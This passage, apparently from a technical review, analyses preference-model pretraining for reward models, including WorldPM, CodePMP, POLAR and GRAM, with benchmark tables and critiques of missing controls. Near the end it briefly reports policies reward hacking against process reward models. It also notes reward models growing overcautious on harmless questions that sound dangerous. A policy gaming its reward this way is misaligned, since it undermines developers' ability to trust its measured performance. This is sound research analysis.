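The labels also assume that human text is better than model text, which is no longer a safe assumption. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose high-quality assistant replies, and crowdworkers who compared these with replies from the team's trained assistant preferred the assistant about 57% of the time. The team warned that this result may not reflect real-world tasks, but for these replies, labeling the human text as better every time would have been wrong more often than right. The models of 2021 had not gone through RLHF and wrote worse answers, so the labels were probably more accurate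 then. A developer using the method today would have to deliberately choose a weak model to write the worse text, or check the labels in some other way.

### Did PMP help Anthropic's 2022 assistant?

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on up to about 162,000 human comparisons, including 44,000 from attempts to elicit harmful answers. They used PMP before fine-tuning every reward model, so their results don't isolate its effect. The project shows that PMP works as part of a complete system, but the system might have worked as well without it.

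The amount of data makes this a real possibility. The 162,000 human comparisons were more than 30 times the 5,000 pairs in the larger of the two 2021 settings. The advantage of binarized over ranked pairs had already fallen from 5 points at 500 pairs to 2 points at 5,000. If the advantage of PMP over no PMP shrinks in a similar way, little of it may have remained at 162,000.

Missing controls also make it unclear how much the crowdworkers' comparisons contributed. On Anthropic's earlier test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, far more often than plain language models did. Bai and colleagues took this as confirmation that the reward models had learned the right lessons from the crowdworkers' data. But the reward models, unlike the plain language models, had also trained on millions of forum comparisons. Testing a reward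 model after PMP alone would have shown how much of the gain came from the crowdworkers' data.

The same test showed a weakness that PMP did not prevent. The worst mistake was on a question about how a US presidential election works. One answer was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent but contained invented numbers, such as a total of 270 electors (the real total is 538). The reward models strongly preferred the second. The team suspected that this happened because researchers had written the wrong answer, whereas the reward models had trained only on model-written answers. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but during PMP the models had already trained on enormous amounts of human writing from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Training on forum votes may even have encouraged the mistake, since answers that amount to "I don't know"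 rarely earn votes.

PMP also did not give the reward models a lasting sense of what is harmful. When the team fine-tuned them only on helpfulness comparisons, they did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse happened when they were fine-tuned only on harmlessness. About 42,000 helpfulness comparisons were enough to override whatever the models had learned about harm from the forums. This should reassure developers who worry that Reddit's tastes will survive in the finished reward model, but it also gives them less reason to hope that PMP will fill gaps in the human data.

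One result may show that the forum votes influenced the trained policies. The team measured the probabilities its models assigned to popular and unpopular answers from Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network. After RLHF, the policies separated the two kinds of answer more clearly than the language model they started from, although their human feedback contained little code. This could be an effect of the Stack Exchange votes used to train the reward model. The policies could equally have learned a general preference for helpful answers that also applies to code. Only a comparison with a policy trained without PMP could distinguish these explanations.

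A shared PMP stage can also make flaws in reward models harder to detect. To check for overfitting, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one and used the other to check its progress. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, when the reward model used for training began to give higher scores than the other. The team cautioned that the two reward models might fail in the same ways. Both had gone through pretraining and PMP. If both had learned from forum votes to overrate confident answers, a policy could raise both scores by sounding confident, and the check would not reveal the problem.

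## What happens when forum comparisons are scaled to 15 million pairs?

Training on more forum votes makes a reward model better at spotting flawed answers and, if the model is large enough, at recognizing correct ones. It improves judgments about matters of taste much less. These are the main findings of *WorldPM*, a 2025 project in which Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University scaled PMP to 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, using models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

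The project also tested PMP with far more fine-tuning data than the 500 and 5,000 pairs in Anthropic's 2021 experiments, and the benefit shrank as that data grew. For the largest model, PMP added an average of 3.3 points across 18 tests after fine-tuning on about 7,000 comparisons, but only 0.3 points after 800,000.

### How votes become comparisons

For each question, the team randomly picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and marked the one with the higher total as better. An answer the asker had accepted got one extra upvote. An answer with 12 votes therefore beats one with 11, though the two would have tied under Anthropic's rounded logarithm.

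Pairs whose answers differed by only a few votes turned out to be usable. The team trained separate models on pairs with gaps of 1 to 2 votes, 3 to 5, 6 to 10, and 11 or more. The narrowest pairs produced the lowest RewardBench score (79.9, compared with about 85 for the others) but the highest score on RM-Bench, and the averages over five benchmarks differed by only about 1 point. Most questions on the site have a single answer and many answers have no votes, so requiring a larger gap would discard much of the remaining data.

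The paper says its approach is consistent with Anthropic's finding that "binary" comparisons work better than ranked ones. But its loss compares the two answers directly, and neither its printed training examples nor the sample code in the model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* contains GOOD or BAD labels. The team apparently used "binary" to mean a choice between two answers and trained on plain ranked pairs, the format that transferred less well in Anthropic's tests. It also left out Anthropic's extra next-token loss, so the models were trained only to score answers.

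The starting checkpoints were probably base models, since the paper calls them Qwen2.5 and uses "Instruct" only for the policies. The team still put the forum posts into Qwen's chat format, with an empty system prompt, and read the score at the end-of-text token.

Each model made one pass over the data in batches of about 10,000 pairs. The team chose this size because larger batches gave better results over 256 training steps. But with the number of steps fixed, larger batches also meant more data, so the test doesn't show that they use data better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* provides a better check, since it adopted nearly the same batch size and a constant learning rate for its own reward models and reached the same final accuracy with about 35% less compute.

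### Which forum has the most useful votes?

Before the large runs, the team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it without further fine-tuning. Two of the test sets come from the PPE benchmark. One contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the other contains answers that a program checked against a known solution.

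| Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Arena votes | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 84.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 |

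Before filtering, the model trained on Stack Exchange did best on every benchmark. It also beat ArmoRM, an open reward model trained on ordinary preference data, on RMB and on the Arena votes, although the Stack Exchange model had not been trained on any comparisons between two assistant answers.

A model trained only on the mathematics board scored almost as well on RewardBench as one trained on the whole site. Models trained only on programming questions, or only on the 170 or so smaller boards, also came within about a point of the full-site model. Voters on all these boards presumably reward answers that are correct, complete and clear, and those qualities also matter in a chatbot's replies. A developer looking for more data should therefore care more about how a forum's users vote than about covering every topic.

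For the filtered rows, the team removed pairs in which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes. Filtering raised Quora's RewardBench score by 16 points, to about the level of Stack Exchange. Quora's weakness therefore seems to come more from how its users vote than from what they write. But part of the gain may come from the smaller model learning the larger model's preferences.

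The team also trained models on the pairs that the filter had rejected. These models got only 16% to 20% of RewardBench items right, so they usually preferred the response that the benchmark counts as worse. The team argued that the votes still record real human preferences, that filtering replaces them with a reward model's preferences, and that a large model can learn what the conflicting votes have in common. It left the 15 million pairs in the main runs unfiltered.

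*Skywork-Reward-V2* reaches the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Skywork swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that its screening had discarded, then added those pairs back to the training data. The average score of its 8-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

The checked answers support Skywork's view, at least for questions with a right answer. Models trained on the rejected votes picked the correct solution 35% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Benchmarks can't settle the dispute on questions of taste, because it is about whose taste the reward model should have. In practice, the choice matters little on Stack Exchange, where filtering 800,000 pairs raised the RewardBench score by half a point.

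### Which abilities improve with scale?

The team measured the Bradley-Terry loss (lower is better) on 12 test sets during training and sorted the test sets into three groups.

The adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a planted flaw, such as a false fact or a polished reply to a different question. On all three tests, every model's loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by the same percentage. If one doubling cuts the loss by 5%, for example, ten doublings cut it by about 40% but require about 1,000 times as much data.

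The objective tests cover code, mathematics, science knowledge and precise instructions, with checked answers. Here model size mattered much more:

- The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six tests.
- The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instructions, but got worse on a harder coding test and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
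- The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

The team calls this an emergent ability. They tested only three model sizes, with none between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the results can't show where in that range the change happens or whether it is sudden. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn from a vote for a correct answer only if it can recognize why the answer is correct. A smaller model may treat the same vote as noise, or as a reward for something superficial.

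The subjective tests use judgments from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss on these tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was clearly worse than the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which were about equal.

Safety scores followed none of these patterns. On RewardBench's safety items, the two larger models leveled off above 90% accuracy. On RMB's harmlessness test, the smallest model improved throughout, the middle one leveled off and the largest got worse. Late in training, the models did worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those about weapons in a video game. Training on more forum votes seems to have made them too cautious, so a developer would still need separate safety comparisons.

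Skywork's experiments are the closest thing to an outside check on scaling. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data made its reward model no better than the initial one, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving the results. Skywork noted that this partly agrees with the finding that subjective preferences don't scale. Its pairs came from more than 40 public collections, many with labels written by language models, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from Stack Exchange, but it does show that a large number of comparisons is not enough by itself.

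### Why didn't the subjective tests improve?

The team's main explanation is style. People tend to vote for longer answers, and early in training the models relied on length even more than the voters did. The models were right about 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same while the second kept rising. Reliance on headings, lists and bold text also fell, though it was weaker to begin with.

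PMP passes on the voters' bias toward long answers and at first exaggerates it. More data and larger models reduce the exaggeration, but the scores still followed length more closely than the votes did.

A model that gives less weight to length will score lower on a test whose judges prefer long answers. In the model card, Qwen argues more generally that a subjective judgment averages many qualities, and a model may get better at predicting some while getting worse at others. HelpSteer2's separate ratings are consistent with this explanation, because loss rose on complexity and verbosity, the two ratings most closely tied to length.

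To test the explanation, the team gave the prediction extra terms for length and formatting:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two scores, $Z$ holds the differences in length and formatting, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that best fit the test labels. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the Arena votes. But more training data still didn't help, and the team calls that an open question.

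Errors in the labels are another part of the answer. One Arena user asked whether $a+c$ always divides $b+d$ when $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The user preferred a false "proof" that it does to a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76. This difference of 2.60 corresponds to a predicted probability of 93% that the counterexample would be preferred. Since the user chose the false proof, the model's correct ranking produced a loss of 2.67, almost four times the 0.69 that equal scores would have given.

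Loss can also be a misleading measure here. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the labels and always separates the two answers by 2 points. Its average loss is about 0.73, which is worse than if it gave both answers the same score. So if training spreads the scores further apart, loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the team's corrected loss, which uses the weight $\alpha$ to rescale the scores, didn't fall with more data either.

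Whether more votes help on subjective questions also depends partly on the judge and its instructions. The team had Qwen2.5 7B Instruct write 256 answers to each prompt and let WorldPM pick the best. As training went on, the chosen answers became shorter. On Arena Hard, a test whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only which answer people would prefer, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs.

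### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped abruptly while its gradients briefly spiked. The team calls this a "moment of epiphany" and suggests that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

The evidence for this reading is weak. It comes from one run, and a training curve can also jump because the optimizer became briefly unstable or because the later data was easier to predict. Repeating the run with the data in a different order would help distinguish these explanations. If the jump moved or disappeared, the data would be the more likely cause.

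The fine-tuning results don't show a matching jump. The team fine-tuned checkpoints of the 72-billion-parameter model from 5, 10 and 15 million pairs on HelpSteer2 and, separately, on UltraFeedback. Most of the benefit had appeared by 5 million pairs. After that, scores on checked answers rose fairly steadily, while subjective results fluctuated, though later checkpoints generally did better. Only the 15-million-pair checkpoint came after the drop at 12.6 million, so it should have stood out if the model had learned something much more useful at that point.

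### How much fine-tuning data does it replace?

The most useful experiments for a developer compare reward models fine-tuned from WorldPM with ones fine-tuned directly from Qwen2.5. The team used three data sets: about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from RLHFlow. The paper calls all three human preference data, though UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

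The table shows selected results for the 72-billion-parameter model, without and then with WorldPM.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
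| Trick questions (Chat Hard) | 84.9 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 | 84.2 → 84.5 |
| Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The paper reports these gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. The rise on MBPP-Plus from 70.5 to 78.8 is 8.3 percentage points, but the paper lists it as 11.7%.

The overall pattern is clearer in averages over all 18 accuracy tests, calculated from the paper's scores. The gains are rounded separately.

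| Model size | Comparisons | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 2.6 |
| 7 billion | 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 billion | 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 1.3 |
| 72 billion | 7,000 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| 72 billion | 100,000 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 1.4 |
| 72 billion | 800,000 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 0.3 |

With WorldPM and 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, both models beat the versions trained on 100,000 comparisons without WorldPM. The smaller model also came within 0.1 points of the version trained on 800,000, and the larger one within 0.8. These results are stronger evidence than the 2021 experiments that PMP can replace a large amount of preference data. They don't show exactly how much, because the three data sets also differ in quality and subject, and HelpSteer2's comparisons are unusually careful.

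With 800,000 comparisons, PMP is hard to justify for the 72-billion-parameter model. Seven of the 18 scores fell, and the average gain of 0.3 points could easily be luck. The team reported only one run per setting, and two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with identical settings differed by about a point. The team reports that larger models gain more on objective tests, but this holds only for the two smaller data sets. With 800,000 comparisons, the average gain on those tests was 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.8 at 72 billion. Perhaps the larger model could learn most of what the forum votes offer from the 800,000 comparisons alone.

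All these scores include the correction for length and formatting, which a reward model in ordinary use doesn't get. Without the correction, the benefit is larger in some cases. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on OffsetBias without WorldPM and 82.4 with it, a gain of 18.6 points, compared with 7.7 when the correction is applied. Much of PMP's benefit to a small model therefore seems to be that it makes the model less likely to favor answers merely for being long or neatly formatted.

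### Does WorldPM train better policies?

The team first tested best-of-N sampling, choosing among 64 answers from Qwen2.5 Instruct models. On Arena Hard, WorldPM raised scores in all six cases, by 2.2 to 4.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter models and by 0.4 to 1.2 points with the 72-billion ones. Results on AlpacaEval were less consistent, and with 800,000 comparisons the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 2.3 points.

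The team then trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's in-house preference data, starting one of them from WorldPM. They used each reward model to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO.

| Test | Reward model without WorldPM | Reward model with WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |
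| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The 4.6-point gain in creative writing is surprising, because more forum votes had not helped on subjective tasks such as writing. A better starting point for fine-tuning may therefore improve judgments of taste even when training on forum votes alone does not.

The first five tests in the table are Qwen's own, and outsiders can't repeat them. They follow the method of Arena Hard, so an AI judge decides the results. The gains on the public tests are smaller. The paper doesn't give the policy's scores before reinforcement learning or the number of in-house comparisons. The second omission matters more, because the fine-tuning results suggest PMP's benefit depends heavily on that number.

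A partly independent test agrees with these results but doesn't isolate the effect of PMP. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (POLAR) uses PPO to train four policies with each of five conventional reward models, including the UltraFeedback version of WorldPM-72B. Of the five, WorldPM gave every policy its highest average over 20 benchmarks, 0.2 to 2.2 points ahead of the next best. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy, the other four reward models each lowered the scores for both code and mathematics, whereas WorldPM kept code level and raised mathematics from 67.6 to 69.6. This fits WorldPM's strength on checked answers. But WorldPM has 72 billion parameters and the largest of the other four has 27 billion, so size may explain its lead. Three researchers also worked on both WorldPM and POLAR.

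### Are the votes responsible for the gains?

WorldPM's training data contains about 30 billion tokens of questions and answers. A reward model that starts from WorldPM has therefore been trained on more text than one that starts from Qwen2.5, as well as on the votes. To show how much of the gain comes from the votes, the team would have needed a control model trained on the same pages, or on other text, with the ordinary next-token loss and the same amount of compute. They did not train one.

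Some indirect evidence suggests that the votes matter. The 7-billion-parameter model learned almost opposite preferences from the pairs the filter kept and the pairs it rejected, even though both sets contain the same kind of text. The labels must therefore strongly affect the scores of a model trained only on forum data. It is less certain whether they also account for the improvement after fine-tuning.

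The study also lacks a control that starts from a chat checkpoint. If the comparison models did start from Qwen2.5's base versions, the results don't show how much PMP would add to an Instruct model.

Qwen2.5 may also have been pretrained on many of the same forum pages, since Stack Exchange is public and widely copied. Some of those pages list the most popular answers first, so a large model could predict some votes from memory, and its improvement on forum data would then overstate how much better it judges answers. Memory of forum pages wouldn't directly explain better results on separate benchmarks, unless the benchmarks' questions also appear on the forum. The paper describes no check for that, whereas Skywork removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

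Other developers seem to have made little use of WorldPM so far. Qwen released the 72-billion-parameter model and its three fine-tuned versions, and advises users to fine-tune the main model before relying on its scores. The page for the main model showed 18 downloads in a month. Hugging Face lists five models that cite *WorldPM*, including at least one of Qwen's own. One Hugging Face user, ff670, trained the main model further on text and code to make a base model for supervised fine-tuning, not a reward model. The later reward models from Skywork, Shopee and NVIDIA start from ordinary chat or reasoning models.

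Size and cost may be enough to explain this, since a 72-billion-parameter reward model is expensive to run. Another possible reason, suggested by the team's discussion, is that more forum votes help most with code and mathematics, where developers can often do without a learned reward model. For subjective tasks, the team expects better annotation to help more than additional votes.

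## Can the comparisons for pretraining be made without human votes?

Developers can produce millions of comparisons without human votes by using a simple rule to label one text as better. One such rule is that a larger model's program is better than a smaller model's. Pretraining on these comparisons has made reward models more accurate when labeled data was scarce. In one project, it led to better policies even where the reward model's accuracy stayed the same. None of the projects below tested it against the main alternative, a single stage of training on millions of carefully curated comparisons.

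Some rules for making these comparisons depend more than others on assumptions about quality. *CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pairs programs written by a strong model with programs written by a weak one. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR, which trains a model to recognize when two texts have the same author. In its first stage, which uses no labels, *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write pairs of answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* pairs image captions with corrupted copies.

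| Method | Training text | What counts as better | When the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePMP | Two programs for the same description | The larger model's program | The smaller model's program is as good |
| POLAR | Continuations of the same text by two models | The one by the author of a reference text | Both models write equally well |
| GRAM, first stage | Two answers to the same prompt | Neither; the model learns to write both | The later task covers a different subject |
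| Caption corruption | A web caption and an edited copy | The original | The original is wrong, or the edit leaves a giveaway such as length |

### A strong model against a weak one

Yu and colleagues started with source code from GitHub. A DeepSeek coding model with 6.7 billion parameters described what each piece of code does, then wrote a new program from the description. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote another. The team always labeled the larger model's program as better, without running either one to check. The data set covers 28 million files and 19 billion tokens. The two models' programs average 195 and 190 tokens, so it's hard to tell them apart by length.

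The labels are noisy. GPT-4o agreed with 75% of them and with 72% of the labels in CodeUltraFeedback, a more expensive set of code comparisons. The rule also depends on both models coming from one family. The larger DeepSeek model was stronger on every coding skill the team measured, while models from different families had uneven strengths.

The team pretrained Qwen2 models on these pairs, adding a next-token loss on the better program, as Anthropic did in 2021. They then fine-tuned the models to judge reasoning. Accuracy on math solutions rose from 72.3% to 81.9% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 87.8% to 92.7% at 7 billion. The gains on two sets of logic questions were smaller, between 1.2 and 3.6 points.

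With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model picked correct answers as well as a model without pretraining did with 40,000. This 80-fold advantage shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. The result is also weak evidence about the cost of human feedback, because the math pairs came from Math-Shepherd, a data set labeled by an automatic procedure.

Pretraining also made best-of-N sampling more reliable. On the HumanEval coding test, a single answer from a DeepSeek model was correct 71.3% of the time. When a reward model without pretraining chose among 256 answers, accuracy fell to 67.1%. With pretraining, accuracy peaked at 76.8% with eight answers and was 72.0% with 256. The benefit extended to a policy much larger than the models that had written the training pairs. For Qwen2.5 32B on competition math, accuracy when choosing among 256 answers was 79.8% with pretraining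 and 75.2% without.

Outside reasoning, the results were mixed. On a general test of reward models, pretraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary chat from 50% to 94%. But guessing would also score 50%, so the model without pretraining was a weak baseline. The safety score fell from 52% to 49%. Comparisons between two coding models contain little information about when to refuse a request. The smaller model's score on difficult chat also fell, from 54% to 44%.

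The team planned a follow-up that would run the code and use the results as feedback. POLAR and GRAM are instead pretrained without assuming that either text is better.

### Same author or different author

POLAR's pretraining data comes from 184 language models, including 78 training checkpoints of a single one. For each passage of ordinary text, one model writes two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a second model writes another, $b$. The reward model sees $a_1$ as a reference and has to score $a_2$ above $b$:

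$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

The idea builds on the RLHF formula that expresses a reward as the difference between a starting policy and the policy that training on that reward would produce. If a network can already measure how far apart any two policies are, developers only need to specify the policy they want. They do this with a reference answer, and a new answer gets a higher reward the more it resembles the target policy's output.

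Training the 7-billion-parameter version on 3.6 trillion tokens took about 160,000 GPU-hours. Almost 99% of those tokens came from base models, although the policies that developers train with a reward model are usually chat models. The team then fine-tuned the reward model on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. The best answer served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the third.

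Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 47.4 across 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 49.6 after training with the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, and 56.3 after training with POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model. But POLAR had a reference answer for every prompt, written by a model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The competing reward models generally did worse when given the same references, which they had not been trained to use.

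Controls separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the references. All the reward models in this table used the same human rankings. The policy, InternLM3 8B Instruct, started with an average score of 56.5.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 1.8B | Policy score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without pretraining | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
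| Without pretraining or references | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

At 7 billion parameters, 160,000 GPU-hours of pretraining did not improve preference accuracy; the whole gain came from the references. Pretraining did improve the policies trained with the reward models. It accounts for 3.2 points of the smaller POLAR model's 5.0-point lead over a conventional reward model, and for 2.4 points of the larger model's 3.5-point lead. A developer who measured only preference accuracy would have missed this benefit.

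The reference answers alone also can't explain the policy gains. When the team fine-tuned InternLM3 directly on them, its average stayed at 56.4.

The claim that POLAR saves labels is weaker. The paper contrasts POLAR's 150,000 labeled examples with tens of millions for other reward models, and lists 40 million for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. But the Skywork model it tested was trained on only 80,000 comparisons, about half as many as POLAR.

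Learning to recognize an answer's author does not by itself make a model good at judging quality. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 66.3% of the time, about the same as an OpenAI embedding model that measured how similar each answer was to the reference (65.5%). After fine-tuning, the model still partly relies on this similarity. In one example, the question is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference answer is 3. An identical answer scored 0.7 and a wrong one −9.5. A correct answer that spelled out the word first scored −6.5, closer to the wrong answer's score than to that of the identical answer.

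The team also found that the pretraining loss fell predictably in models of up to 1 billion parameters, by about 8% for every tenfold increase in compute. This loss measures how well a model distinguishes between policies, so a steady fall doesn't guarantee equally steady gains in the policies trained with that model.

### Learning to write both answers

GRAM is a generative reward model that takes a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". In its first training stage, it is given only the prompt and learns to generate both answers, one after the other, with no label marking either as better. This stage is meant to teach the model which answers people are likely to encounter, so that it needs fewer labels to learn which ones they prefer.

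Wang and colleagues started from Llama Instruct models and took 400,000 answer pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data, ignoring the labels. In the second stage, they trained the models on labeled comparisons. They used label smoothing, which adds a penalty for large differences between the scores $z_c$ and $z_r$ of the correct and incorrect labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z_c - z_r) + \epsilon\,(z_c - z_r)$$

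With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 90%, so training no longer pushes that probability toward 100%.

The 8-billion-parameter GRAM scored 85.1 on RewardBench, 11 points above a conventional scalar reward model trained on the same preference data. The first stage, which uses unlabeled data, added 4.4 of those points. The rest came from switching from a scalar to a generative model, which raised the score from 74.1 to 80.0, and from label smoothing, which raised it to 80.7. At 3 billion parameters, the unlabeled stage added 4.6 points. Most of the improvement from unlabeled data came from the first 200,000 pairs.

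The topic of the unlabeled answers matters a lot. In another test, the team pretrained models in different ways, each with 100,000 unlabeled pairs, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabeled pretraining data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General answers, summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General answers, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

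Answers on other subjects gave 60% as much benefit as summaries. Unlabeled answers to prompts from a specialized task are therefore worth collecting, even if the developer can't pay people to judge them.

The paper also reports that GRAM needed only 3,000 labeled summary comparisons to reach 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. That overstates how much labeling GRAM saves, because it had already trained on a large set of general labeled comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which includes some about summaries.

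Two later projects use unlabeled data to train reward models that explain their choices. *GRAM-R²* (2025) has the model train itself to produce a rationale with each preference. *ConsistRM* (2026) creates labels from the consistency of the model's own judgments and also rewards critiques that agree with one another. Substituting consistency for correctness is risky because a model can be consistently wrong, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

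### How much does the starting model already know?

If a reward model can learn from such crude labels, it may already contain most of what it needs. The caption experiments test this more directly because they leave the language model's weights unchanged and train only a linear head on top. The language model is Qwen3-VL, a chat model that handles images and text. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the head has 2,048 weights.

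The comparisons come from simple edits to captions. For example, an edit might turn a red fence blue in a caption about two horses, and the head has to score the original higher. A single processor core made 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

A conventional reward model computes its score from the last layer's hidden state. In the team's 4-billion-parameter run, using an earlier layer instead raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The best layer was 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the 4-billion one, and 12 below in both the 8- and 32-billion ones. The last layers prepare the next-token prediction, which may be why information about the quality of the whole answer is easier to extract from slightly earlier layers.

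With the right layer, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The head only learned to weigh features the network already computed, so it can't have learned to recognize horses or fences from the pairs. This fits the view that reward-model training mostly reuses information already in the starting model. It also suggests that some of the benefit of PMP could come from moving this information to where the scoring head can use it, although no one has tested that in a text model.

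However, the starting models were Instruct versions, so some of the useful features may come from post-training rather than pretraining. The team also used a labeled benchmark to choose the layer, so the method still needs some human judgments.

The choice of comparisons matters as much as the layer. When the worse caption came from a different image, the head reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. The team attributes this to such pairs amplifying a shortcut based on length and style. When the team instead paired human captions with model-written ones, the head scored 36%, well below chance, and preferred captions that described objects missing from the image. This is a clearer failure of the human-over-model rule than anything in Anthropic's 2021 tests.

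Even good edits can leave the reward unclear. Two heads trained on different sets of edited captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details. The team got its best caption selection from a head trained on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, which a program had checked, but that head did worse on the benchmarks than the heads it replaced. Like POLAR's policy scores, this result is a reason not to choose a pretraining method by benchmark accuracy alone.

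One text-only version, *Scaling reward modeling without human supervision* (Fan et al., 2026), treats the real continuation of a web page as better than continuations taken from other pages in the same batch. This resembles the rule that failed for captions from different images, so it may allow similar shortcuts.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, drew the labels from a language model's own probabilities. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, which normally requires a person or program to find the first mistake. The team inserted a plus sign after each step assumed to be correct and a minus sign after the first assumed mistake, at step $j$. They then measured how plausible the language model found those signs:

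$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

Here $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. The team scored several solutions together so that the model could use the earlier ones as examples. They also trained a copy of the model to find the positions with the highest scores.

The trained copy was up to 15 points better at finding the first mistake than the original model judging each solution separately. It also gave policies less opportunity for reward hacking than a process reward model trained on correct labels, though some hacking still occurred. The method's obvious weakness is that the signs record the model's own judgments. The joint score could even be high when every solution received the same label, wherever the mistakes were, so the team had to add a correction.

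*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes a policy's reward directly from a scoring model's token probabilities, without preference labels or written judgments. This removes the need for a comparison set, but the reward then depends entirely on what the scoring model already assigns high probability to.

### One large, curated stage

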